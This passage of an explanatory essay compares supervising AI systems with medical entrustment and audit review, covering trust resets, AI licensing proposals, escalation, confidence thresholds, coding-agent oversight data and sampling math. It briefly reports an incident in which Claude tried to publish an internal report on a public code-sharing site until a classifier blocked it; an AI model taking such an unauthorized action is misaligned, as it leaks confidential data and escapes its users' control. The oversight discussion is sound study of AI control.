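A lawyer who tests the tool on the contracts at the top of the folder will more likely than not conclude that it is perfect. Testing each kind of contract separately also lets the lawyer do better than accept or reject the tool as a whole. The lawyer can trust the summaries of the standard contracts and read the 200 difficult ones, which account for 30 of the 38 expected errors.

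A lawyer has a harder time knowing whether the tool has stayed the same. National Law Review notes that changes between the test and the real work may affect the model, the component that retrieves passages, the software that reads the documents, the prompt or a setting at the vendor. If the vendor replaces the document reader on Wednesday, a test from Monday is weak evidence about Friday's summaries of scanned contracts. The article recommends tests that are recent, specific to the matter, and tied to the actual tool and documents. That is a good standard and much stricter than "prior experience".

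### What a track record means for an AI system

In some ways, an AI system can be tested far more thoroughly than any resident. A doctor may need years to perform 500 colonoscopies, while a developer can run a model on thousands of old cases in a day, including rare emergencies that a resident might never see in training. How many cases are enough is a sampling question. The results also apply to every copy of the model that runs with the same instructions and tools, whereas one resident's record is no evidence about the next resident. Because the copies are so similar, though, they tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

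*Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between presumptive trust, based on credentials, swift trust, based on first impressions, and grounded trust, based on accumulated evidence. For an AI tool, a vendor's benchmark scores support only presumptive trust, and an afternoon of trying it out supports only swift trust. A lawyer who has "used it for months without problems" may still have grounds only for swift trust if nobody checked the output.

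Even a carefully kept record can overstate a worker's competence, because it contains only the errors the reviewer noticed. Test cases with known answers avoid this problem, as long as the answers are right.

A deeper difficulty is that AI competence is uneven. Supervisors of people assume that someone who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. A resident who can manage a complicated delivery can almost certainly read a wall clock. With AI, that inference fails surprisingly often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were written in groups of four close variants.

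The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. All five scored 100% when one success per group was enough, so they were capable but unreliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, but they still matter for entrustment. To estimate the number of errors in a large batch of work, a supervisor should use the single-try figure, since 97% accuracy means about 300 errors in 10,000 outputs. To decide whether to stop checking one kind of task, the supervisor needs the consistency figure, because a single success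 is poor evidence that the system will succeed again when someone rewords the request. Running each test case several times, with small changes, gives better evidence.

Broad grants of trust are therefore riskier for AI than for doctors. Educators sometimes bundle many small activities into one EPA, so that one certificate covers them all. An AI system should earn trust for one kind of task at a time, with drafting and acting treated as separate tasks. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reflects part of this distinction, with one guideline on verifying AI-assisted work and another on systems with authority to act.

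The supervisor also needs to know whether the system will ask for help. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues give humility a key role in entrustment, because a supervisor who is not watching relies on it. By humility they mean that trainees know their limits and are willing to seek help. Models are often overconfident, so a high score on ordinary cases is not enough to justify the equivalent of level 3. A supervisor can test whether the system asks for help by mixing in cases it should hand over, such as a contract with a missing page, and counting how many it hands over.

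### Proposals to license clinical AI

Several groups have proposed putting AI through something like a doctor's training. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. The clearance system suits general-purpose models poorly, since one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third add tools. Bressman and colleagues propose licensing such models instead.

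Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how an AI system would take exams in defined skills and then go through a supervised pilot, its "residency". The license would specify what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each health system would decide which of those functions to allow, and could withdraw permission if results fell below a threshold. The licensing board would require new benchmark tests every year and could suspend or revoke the license. Developers would become liable for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with more autonomy, while the supervising clinician and institution would remain liable for higher-risk ones. Lawyers, by contrast, keep their professional responsibility however good the tool is.

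Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first have to match or beat the median recent test-taker on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it might get a license to take histories and recommend next steps in one clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would last a year or two. Bergman favors eventually removing the human reviewer. He argues that AI cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians if it only assists clinicians.

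The first proposal would give developers a license for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* The second would license a system in a particular setting. Bergman argues that clinical risk arises where people deploy a model, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis-prediction program, as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. The second approach seems better, because the same base model can behave differently with different instructions or patient records. The first proposal also includes local vetting, though, so the two differ less than they seem to.

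Exams are probably the weakest part of both plans. Medical boards can use exams for people because someone who passes also has many ordinary abilities that nobody needs to test. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that a model may pass exam questions and still fail on local protocols or ambiguous accounts from patients. The supervised period would therefore have to supply most of the evidence of competence.

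Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) raise institutional objections to the first proposal in their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call responsibility for the system's decisions and liability for its errors "a thorny question", and they doubt whether licensing boards could easily acquire the necessary expertise. They also expect that a central regulator would still have to assess possible harms before deployment.

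*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a more cautious plan than independent practice. People review all of a system's output until there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably. Even then, the system may act only in clearly defined uses and under continued supervision. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals already reduces review in phases.

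Entrustment may also require benevolence, which tests of skill cannot measure. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues propose judging AI tools used in medical education on ability, integrity and benevolence. They define benevolence in AI as alignment with ethical principles. In the earlier work on trainees, benevolence separates trusting someone from betting on them. A supervisor can measure an AI system's ability on test cases but has much less evidence about its aims, so relying on it is still closer to an informed bet than to trust.

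### When to reset trust

A developer could easily replace a system's model before a one-year license expires. If that happens in the second month, the new model may operate for ten months under a license based on the old model's exam results. Both licensing proposals include monitoring between renewals, which may catch a decline in performance, but only after it has affected some patients.

It is safer to reset trust when something changes. A record belongs to one version of a system, doing one kind of task, in one setting. When any of those changes, the supervisor should go back to closer review until the new combination has passed the relevant tests. In practice, that could mean the following:

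| What happens | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| The model changes | Reviews all output until the system passes the full set of tests again, then checks more than before for a fixed period |
| The prompt, document reader, search component or a setting changes | Does the same for the tasks that the change could affect |
| The system gets a new kind of task, or permission to act where it only drafted | Starts with full review, whatever its record elsewhere |
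| The documents, patients or customers change | Tests the system on a sample of the new cases before reducing review |
| The system makes a serious error of a kind that the tests did not include | Returns to full review for that kind of task and adds similar cases to the tests |
| Several months pass with no known change | Runs the tests again, in case there was an unannounced one |

The fourth row corresponds to the resident who moves to a referral center, and the last row resembles the expiry date on an EPA, which is there because a surgeon's skill fades without practice. A fixed model doesn't lose skill this way, but its user may not know when the model has been changed.

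Full review can contain most of the damage from a bad update. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs contain an error, and a reviewer checks a random tenth of the outputs and catches 70% of the errors in them. About 93 errors remain. If an update triples the error rate and the reviewer still checks only a tenth, 279 remain. If the reviewer checks everything, 90 remain, slightly fewer than before the update. But the reviewer probably can't maintain the same catch rate for long with ten times as much to read, so the tests need to be quick.

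Supervisors need separate scores for each kind of task. Suppose a test set has 900 routine cases and 100 unusual ones, and the old model got 2% of each wrong, or 20 in total. The new model gets 9 routine cases and 6 unusual ones wrong. The overall error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, but the error rate on unusual cases has tripled to 6%. The supervisor could reasonably review routine cases less and should review unusual ones more.

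If re-earning trust takes three weeks of full review and the vendor changes the model every month, the supervisor will spend most of the year on full review. The supervisor can avoid much of this by keeping a fixed version and moving to a new one on a planned date, though this means using an older model for a while. Before anyone relies on the new version, the supervisor can run it on the tests and on copies of real work. If a vendor neither offers a fixed version nor announces changes, its customers cannot tell which version produced a good record, and for high-stakes work they should keep reviewing the output as if the system were new.

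## When to review, how deeply, and how hard cases get raised

After deciding how risky a task is and how far to trust the worker, a supervisor still has to choose when to review the work. People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages) have much the same choices as doctors and auditors.

| When the supervisor looks | In a hospital or an audit | With an AI agent | What has to go right |
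|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | An attending physician joins the ward round | A user watches and interrupts | The supervisor reacts before the harm happens |
| Before the work takes effect | A partner reads the file before the audit report goes out | A user approves a command | The reviewer really reads it |
| Afterwards | An attending reviews the night's admissions in the morning | An engineer reads the logs | Someone can still undo the error |
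| When the worker asks | A resident phones the doctor on call | The agent stops and asks | The worker recognizes the problem |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. For example, a bank could let a very capable agent prepare payments but require approval before it sends any.

### How attending physicians combine their checks

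Attendings on a ward usually combine several kinds of check. Routine oversight consists of daily rounds and case discussions planned in advance. If something worries them, they move to responsive oversight and examine the patient again or go over the resident's work. They may be responding to a patient who suddenly gets worse, a nurse who reports that the resident is struggling, or an account of the case that doesn't fit the evidence. For example, a team may want to discharge a man with severe lung disease because he is walking around, although his blood test results are very bad. When a problem is beyond the resident's ability, the attending takes over the patient's care. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of research on doctors' training, describes the same progression from routine monitoring to closer vigilance and then to stepping in.

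Attendings also check some work without telling the resident, a practice called backstage oversight. They may look up laboratory results or visit a patient after the resident has gone home. One physician in *Supervisory knowing in practice across medical specialities* describes sitting in an office reading the electronic notes from a ward round while the trainees are still on it. These checks let the attending follow the patient without taking decisions away from the trainee.

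Backstage oversight should be easier with AI agents, because software can record every command they run. Supervisors can also copy the triggers for responsive oversight, looking more closely when a test fails, a customer complains or an agent's summary doesn't match its log. Without such triggers, supervisors would keep doing only light routine checks even when the work has gone wrong.

Supervisors who are not present also depend on what the worker tells them. In *Effects of levels of clinical supervision during simulated ICU scenarios*, senior trainees supervised residents from the bedside or from a distance. The distant supervisors had to get their information through the residents, and when a resident misread the situation, the supervisor's decisions got worse too. A manager who reads only an AI agent's summary of its work is in the same position. A manager who can also read the log or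 the source documents can catch errors that the summary repeats.

### Preventing errors and undoing them

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. Control operates before or during the work and aims to prevent failures. A spending limit is a control, and so is a person who can stop the system in time. Oversight includes review after the fact and governance work such as testing a system before its release. It often aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. Oversight meant to prevent harm still needs a control, because an alarm that detects strange behavior is of little use if nobody can switch the system off.

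Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge the situation quickly enough. Nobody can approve each movement of a car's fuel injector, so engineers build the limits into the machine. When complex software is changed, even its developers often can't tell what the change will do, so watching an agent write the code achieves little. Manheim and Homewood point to automated tests and formal guarantees instead. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the system has already made may add only "a veneer of human oversight".

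Review after the fact works if someone detects the error and can still reverse it, or at least repair most of the damage. Banks, for example, sometimes discover a fraud after the money has moved but in time to reverse the transaction. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that captures this: coverage × detection × remediation. The first two terms are the share of items reviewed, c, and the catch rate, s, from the errors-left formula. Remediation adds r, the share of detected errors that someone can still put right. The expected number of errors whose harm remains is then

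N × e × (1 − c × s × r)

In the earlier example of 10,000 items with 200 errors and a catch rate of 70%, reviewers who check a tenth of the items before release correct 14 errors, because they can fix everything they find (r is 100%). Suppose they could check 30% of the items after release, when nobody is waiting for them to finish. They would correct 21 errors if half of those they found were still reversible, but only about 8 if a fifth were. Checking afterwards corrects more errors than checking first only if more than a third of the errors found are still reversible.

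If an action is irreversible, r is zero, and even perfect review afterwards repairs nothing. Review can still help with later work, since it gives managers a reason to reduce risks and helps them avoid repeating a failure. Manheim and Homewood add that it can warn other firms, but only if companies look for their own failures and disclose them, which they have incentives not to do.

### What an audit reviewer looks for

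Reviewers also have to decide how deeply to read. Under the PCAOB's AS 1201, a reviewer of staff work evaluates whether:

- the staff performed the work and documented it
- the procedures achieved their objectives
- the results support the conclusions

Suppose a junior auditor has to establish that a company's customers owe it the amounts in its accounts. The auditor writes to 40 customers and documents the work by filing the 25 replies, but never follows up with the 15 who did not answer, so the procedure has not achieved its objective. The auditor's memo also concludes that all the balances are correct, which the results do not support because three of the replies dispute the amount. A reviewer who only checked that each step had a signature would miss both problems.

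The same questions apply when an AI agent reports that its code has passed every test and is ready for release. The reviewer can check a log to see whether the agent ran the tests, but also has to determine whether the tests cover the code that changed and whether passing them is enough to justify release. Software can do most of the first check, so the reviewer's time is better spent on the other two, which require understanding what the change is for.

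This review must be finished before the report goes out. That deadline is sensible because investors may start trading on the report the same day, and a later correction can't undo those trades.

### The second look by an uninvolved partner

PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires an engagement quality review, in which someone outside the audit team must also approve a public company's audit report before the company can use it. The reviewer must be independent of the company and know enough to have led the audit. A reviewer from the firm that issues the report must be a partner or the equivalent. Anyone who led either of the two previous audits is normally ineligible, because they would be judging the consequences of their own earlier decisions.

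This reviewer talks to the team and reads selected documents rather than repeating the audit. They evaluate the team's significant judgments, such as where it set materiality, how it responded to the risk of fraud and why it let some misstatements go uncorrected. They also look for significant risks the team missed. The reviewer may approve the report only if, after a careful review, they know of no significant deficiency, such as insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. To stay objective, the reviewer should not make decisions for the team.

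The depth of the review can vary too. Under a standard from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, the reviewer would probably do less on an engagement where the team made fewer significant judgments.

The evidence that these reviews improve audits is encouraging but weak. PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review* reports that reviewers became more involved in the earlier stages of audits, and that there was some evidence of better audits after the standard took effect. The regulator's staff say these findings are not causal evidence. Audits could have improved for other reasons over the same period.

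The most useful part of this practice for AI work is probably its focus on judgments. An agent that builds a sales forecast may make thousands of small calculations but only a few important choices, such as which years of data to leave out. An uninvolved expert could examine those choices in an hour. A fresh copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it may well make the same choices for the same reasons.

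### A trial of closer supervision

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) reports the results of a randomized trial at Massachusetts General Hospital. The hypothesis in the trial registration, Mass General Brigham's *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, was that closer supervision would reduce errors.

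Over nine months, 22 attendings each provided standard and increased supervision, in random order. Under both, they directly supervised the residents' handling of new admissions. Under standard supervision, they discussed existing patients with the residents later in the day. Under increased supervision, they also joined the morning work rounds on those patients. The analysis covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days. Interns in the table below are first-year residents.

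| | Standard supervision | Increased supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes spent discussing existing patients | 202 | 202 |
| Minutes that interns spoke | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

The error rate was about 15% lower under increased supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). If the extra supervision had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds.

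The extra supervision may still have reduced errors, despite the null result. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that its true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer errors to 11% more. A 15% reduction would matter a great deal to a hospital, but a similar trial would need about five times as many patients to have a good chance of confirming one. The result does make a very large benefit unlikely, and the extra supervision clearly reduced the residents' independence.

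The trial tested whether adding a check during the work helps when there is already one a few hours later. It did not compare supervision with no supervision. In both groups, an attending joined the residents for new admissions, was available during the day, and could discuss the other patients later. The Hospitalist points out that the trial took place at a single center whose program emphasizes residents' autonomy, so those residents may have been more used to working alone than most.

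Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation of Anesthesiology Residents’ Supervision Skills* summarizes a systematic review in which supervision of trainees in the operating room either reduced complications, deaths and pain after surgery or made no difference to them. CRICO (2026), a malpractice insurer, reports that 57% of cases alleging a failure to oversee trainees involved death or severe injury, compared with 45% of all cases in the same database. But patients are more likely to sue after a terrible outcome, and the trainees' patients may have been sicker, so we can't infer from these figures how many injuries closer supervision would have prevented.

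For AI oversight, the trial is a reason to measure the benefit of an extra check before adopting it everywhere. The attendings thought well of their own rounds, but their opinion would have been a poor guide to the benefit.

### Why people hesitate to ask for help

A supervisor who is only on call relies on workers to escalate, which means handing a case to someone with more authority or skill. In an audit, staff must speak up about significant disagreements, and the partner must direct them to report significant issues and then check that the team dealt with what they raised.

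A duty to speak up may not be enough when asking for help makes someone look weak. In *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) describe medical trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. A related study, *Preserving Professional Credibility*, followed teaching teams in Canadian hospitals for 216 hours, then used videotaped scenarios in 36 long interviews to explore how trainees decide whether to ask. Trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it fell within their role, but also whether the supervisor was available and approachable, how skilled they felt, how much they wanted to be independent and who would be evaluating them.

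The trainees thought that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. They protected it by preparing reasons why the question mattered, working out a plan before they called, choosing whom to ask and saving questions for a good moment. Some of this is useful, since making a plan forces a resident to think about the problem. Saving questions is more dangerous, because the patient may get worse in the meantime.

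An AI system's training and its users may discourage it from asking questions, even though it has no career to protect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observes that benchmarks focus narrowly on whether agents complete tasks autonomously. An agent that guesses may score better on such a benchmark than one that stops to ask. Users who find the questions annoying can also tell the agent to stop asking. A developer who wants an agent to escalate therefore has to give it credit for the cases it rightly hands over.

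### What a confidence threshold misses

The simplest way to make an AI system escalate is to have it state its confidence in each answer and hand over every case below a threshold. Suppose a system handles 1,000 customers' questions about their insurance, and a person correctly answers every question it hands over. The table compares two systems that make the same number of errors. One is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the other is overconfident.

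| Stated confidence | Answers | Errors by the calibrated system | Errors by the overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 40 | 25 |
| Above 90% | 700 | 28 | 68 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 108 | 108 |

With a threshold of 70%, the person takes 100 questions, and 68 of the calibrated system's errors reach customers. Raising the threshold to 90% triples the person's work and cuts those errors to 28. Nobody looks at the remaining 28 because the system was confident in its answers. With the overconfident system, the higher threshold still lets 68 errors through.

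The supervisor might even prefer the overconfident system. Among the 300 questions it hands over, only 40 of its draft answers are wrong, compared with 80 for the calibrated system, so it looks more accurate if the supervisor sees only those questions. To discover the difference, the supervisor also has to check some of the confident answers.

Where to set the threshold depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that the system's answer is right, L is the loss from a wrong answer and H is the cost of having a person handle the case, then handing it over is worthwhile when

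(1 − p) × L > H, or p < 1 − H ÷ L

If having a person handle a case costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $100, the system should hand over any case where it is less than 90% sure of its answer. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 99%. At $1 million it is 99.999%, and testing whether the system's confidence is accurate at that level would take hundreds of thousands of cases. For stakes that high, it makes more sense to have the system ask a person every time.

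### How users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise AI agents across millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

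Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it resembles an attending who leaves the bedside but keeps reading the notes. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems went unnoticed. Software is also unusually easy to test, as Anthropic notes, so lawyers or doctors might not be able to supervise an agent in the same way.

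Claude Code escalates some decisions itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and another 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. This suggests the model can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

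By August 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped asking users to approve every action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, but such a high rate also suggests that users were approving out of habit. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

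To compare human approval with an automated classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through, so requiring human approval as well would have added very little. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would. Even so, this result makes it hard to defend human approval of every command as a serious safeguard.

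People seem to pay more attention when they review something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan out of taste rather than because it is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. But a plan shows the reviewer the purpose of the work, which a single command often does not, and it arrives before the agent has done anything that needs undoing.

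### Which actions need review first

The irreversible actions that need review before release include sending confidential information outside the company, deleting data that has no backup, making a payment the bank cannot recall, and giving a patient a drug. AI agents may take few such actions. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using Claude and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If that figure is about right, a supervisor who reviewed only the irreversible actions would see one in 125, few enough to read properly.

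The estimate has weaknesses. Claude classified the actions, often without being able to tell whether they were real or part of a test. An action may also be reversible in principle but not in practice. An engineer can restore a deleted customer record from last night's backup, but perhaps not if the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the loss for 60. The supervisor so needs to compare how long an error stays reversible with how long it usually takes someone to find it.

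Supervisors can often lengthen that period. An email system can hold messages for half an hour before sending them, and a database can mark records as deleted and keep them for a month. New code can run on a copy of the system first. Each of these measures leaves time for a later check, so fewer actions need approval in advance.

Some actions will remain dangerous whatever the delay. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Deleting a confidential report does not help once a stranger has copied it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve leaks of this kind, so users who want to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also still advises people to review Claude's actions personally when it makes high-stakes changes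 to the infrastructure that runs a live service.

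## How many items to check: sampling

Most of an AI system's output is neither irreversible nor high-stakes. After setting aside the items that need individual review, a supervisor has to decide how many of the rest to read. That number depends on whether the goal is to find the errors or to estimate how common they are. Checking a small random sample leaves most errors in place, as the errors-left formula implies, but it can give a good estimate of the error rate even in a very large batch.

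Suppose 200 letters in a batch of 10,000 customer letters contain errors. A reviewer who reads 300 at random can expect to find about six of them, enough to tell the supervisor that the error rate is around 2%. But if the reviewer corrects those six, 194 faulty letters remain. In a batch of 1 million letters with the same error rate, reading 300 would give an equally good estimate but leave 19,994 faulty letters. The quality of the estimate depends on how many letters the reviewer reads, but removing most of the errors requires reading most of the batch.

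### How large a clean sample has to be

The easiest result to interpret is a sample with no errors in it. Let p be the tolerable error rate, the highest rate at which the supervisor would still accept the work. If the true rate is p, an item picked at random from a large batch is free of errors with probability 1 − p, and n items are all free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The supervisor wants n to be large enough that bad work would rarely produce a clean sample:

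(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ risk, or n ≥ ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the risk is 5%. To rule out an error rate of 5%, the supervisor needs ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4 items, which rounds up to 59.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer has a catch rate of s, an item shows a visible error with probability p × s, and the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(risk) ÷ ln(1 − p × s)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed, perfect reviewer | Clean items needed, 70% catch rate |
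|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

A reviewer who catches every error needs a sample size of roughly three divided by the error rate they want to rule out, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much reading. At five minutes an item, 59 items take about five hours and 2,995 take about 250.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 59 items would contain no errors slightly less than one time in twenty. The probability that the true rate is below 5% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the supervisor already knew about the work.

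Requiring a sample with no errors also fails a lot of good work. If the tolerable rate is 5% and the true rate is 1%, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error about 45% of the time. Auditors who expect a few errors therefore take a larger sample and allow for them. The AICPA's guide for accountants, *Audit sampling* (1983), raises the sample for a 5% tolerable rate from 59 items to 93 if the auditor expects a 1% error rate, and to 361 if the auditor expects 3%. With 93 items the auditor can accept one error, and work with a true rate of 1% passes about 76% of the time instead of 55%.

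When a sample contains errors, auditors look up the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced it. In AICPA tables reprinted by McGraw Hill, two errors in 100 items give an upper limit of 6.2% at 95% confidence, although the best estimate is 2%. The supervisor should then divide that limit by the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 70%, the upper limit rises to nearly 9%.

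### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

People often assume that a bigger batch needs a proportionally bigger sample. The AICPA guide includes a table of sample sizes for a 5% tolerable rate, an expected rate of 1% and a 5% risk:

| Items in the batch | Sample size |
|---|---|
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 500 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 93 |

A randomly picked item has a 5% chance of containing an error whether the batch has 50 errors in 1,000 items or 5,000 in 100,000. Batch size matters only when the sample is a large part of the batch, because each clean item removed then noticeably raises the error rate among the rest.

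A rule such as "check 10%" is therefore a poor way to measure quality. For a batch of 200 it requires 20 items, and if all 20 are clean the supervisor can rule out only error rates above about 13%. For a batch of 1 million it requires 100,000 items, though a few thousand would be enough for most purposes. People who supervise AI systems can estimate an error rate without checking more items as the volume of output grows.

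### When one error would be a disaster

Suppose that 10 of a system's 100,000 outputs are catastrophic, such as instructions to give a patient ten times the right dose, and that reviewers read a random 5% of the outputs. Each catastrophic output has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If reviewers catch only 70% of the catastrophic outputs they read, the chance that they find none rises to about 70%.

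The reviewers would have read 5,000 outputs by then. A clean sample of that size rules out error rates above 0.06%, which means that up to 60 of the 100,000 outputs could still contain errors. The reviewers would have to read about 26% of the output to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous instructions, and 99.5% to have the same chance of including all ten.

Random sampling is unsuited to errors like these. Software can compare every dose with a safe range, and a pharmacist can read every instruction that falls outside it. Auditors make a similar exception. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, they should individually examine any item they think is too risky to leave to sampling, and sample only the rest. An example of such an item is an invoice so large that an error in it could exceed the tolerable amount for the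 whole account.

### What can go wrong with an audit sample

AS 2315 distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every item would, and auditors can reduce it by taking a larger sample. Nonsampling risk remains even if they check everything, because an auditor may look at a false invoice without noticing anything wrong, or may use a procedure that could not find the error.

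An auditor can write to every customer on a company's list of debtors and learn nothing about sales that the company failed to record. To find those, the auditor has to start from another set of records, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment led to a recorded sale. Supervisors of AI can miss errors in the same way if they check only what the system flags. If a system flags suspicious insurance claims, a sample of the flagged claims shows how many are false alarms, but supervisors also need to sample the unflagged claims to find out how much fraud the system missed.

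In the version of AS 2315 in force until December 15, 2026, the PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level". The cervical screening evidence discussed below makes it hard to believe that this holds for every kind of review.

An auditor can also be wrong in either direction. Incorrect acceptance means approving an account that contains a material misstatement, and incorrect rejection means concluding that a sound account is materially wrong. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency, because the auditor will normally do more tests and discover the mistake, whereas nobody has a reason to look again after an incorrect acceptance.

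### The numbers that audit firms use

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at the Big 4 and two other international firms. For tests of a company's controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment, the firms that gave figures mostly aimed for 90% to 95% confidence and tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10%. They typically planned their samples on the assumption that they would find no failures. These choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 items, so one firm could check well over twice as many items as another when testing the same control.

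For tests of the amounts in the accounts, required confidence ranged from 30% to 96%. Thirty percent sounds reckless, but the sample is only one source of evidence. AS 2315 includes a version of the audit risk model that gives credit for the others. Take the earlier auditor who accepts an audit risk of 5%, with inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%. If the auditor's other tests would miss 30% of the misstatements that get past the controls, the sample may carry a risk of

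0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.33, or 33%

If the tolerable misstatement is 3% of the account, the auditor needs about 37 items instead of 100.

In two of the six firms, an auditor who finds a failure in a control can double the sample and accept the control if no more failures turn up. This weakens the test. A control that fails 10% of the time has about a 9.8% chance of passing a 22-item test that allows no failures. If auditors respond to a single failure by testing another 22 items, and accept the control when those show no failures, its chance of passing rises to 12.2%. An expert at a third firm said that its auditors typically don't expand the sample, because they would probably keep finding failures.

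Another common mistake is to correct an error without projecting it, or estimating how many similar errors lie outside the sample. One expert told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. A reviewer makes this mistake if they check a random 50 of an AI system's 5,000 memos, find one invented citation and correct only that one. The best estimate is that about 100 of the 5,000 memos contain an invented citation.

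### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Four of the six firms emphasized statistical methods for testing amounts, mainly monetary-unit sampling. The auditor samples individual dollars instead of invoices or customers, then examines whichever balance each selected dollar belongs to. A $5,000 balance is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a $50 one, unless $5,000 is large enough to make selection certain.

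In the AICPA's example, customers owe a company $500,000 according to its books, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $15,000 at a 5% risk. For a sample with no errors, the auditor divides the tolerable amount by three, the same three as in the rule of thumb for clean samples. That gives an interval of $5,000 and a sample of 100 dollars. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first $5,000, say the 2,000th dollar, and then takes every 5,000th dollar after it. With some invented balances, the selection might begin like this:

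| Customer | Balance | Running total | Selected dollars in this balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,200 | $1,200 | None |
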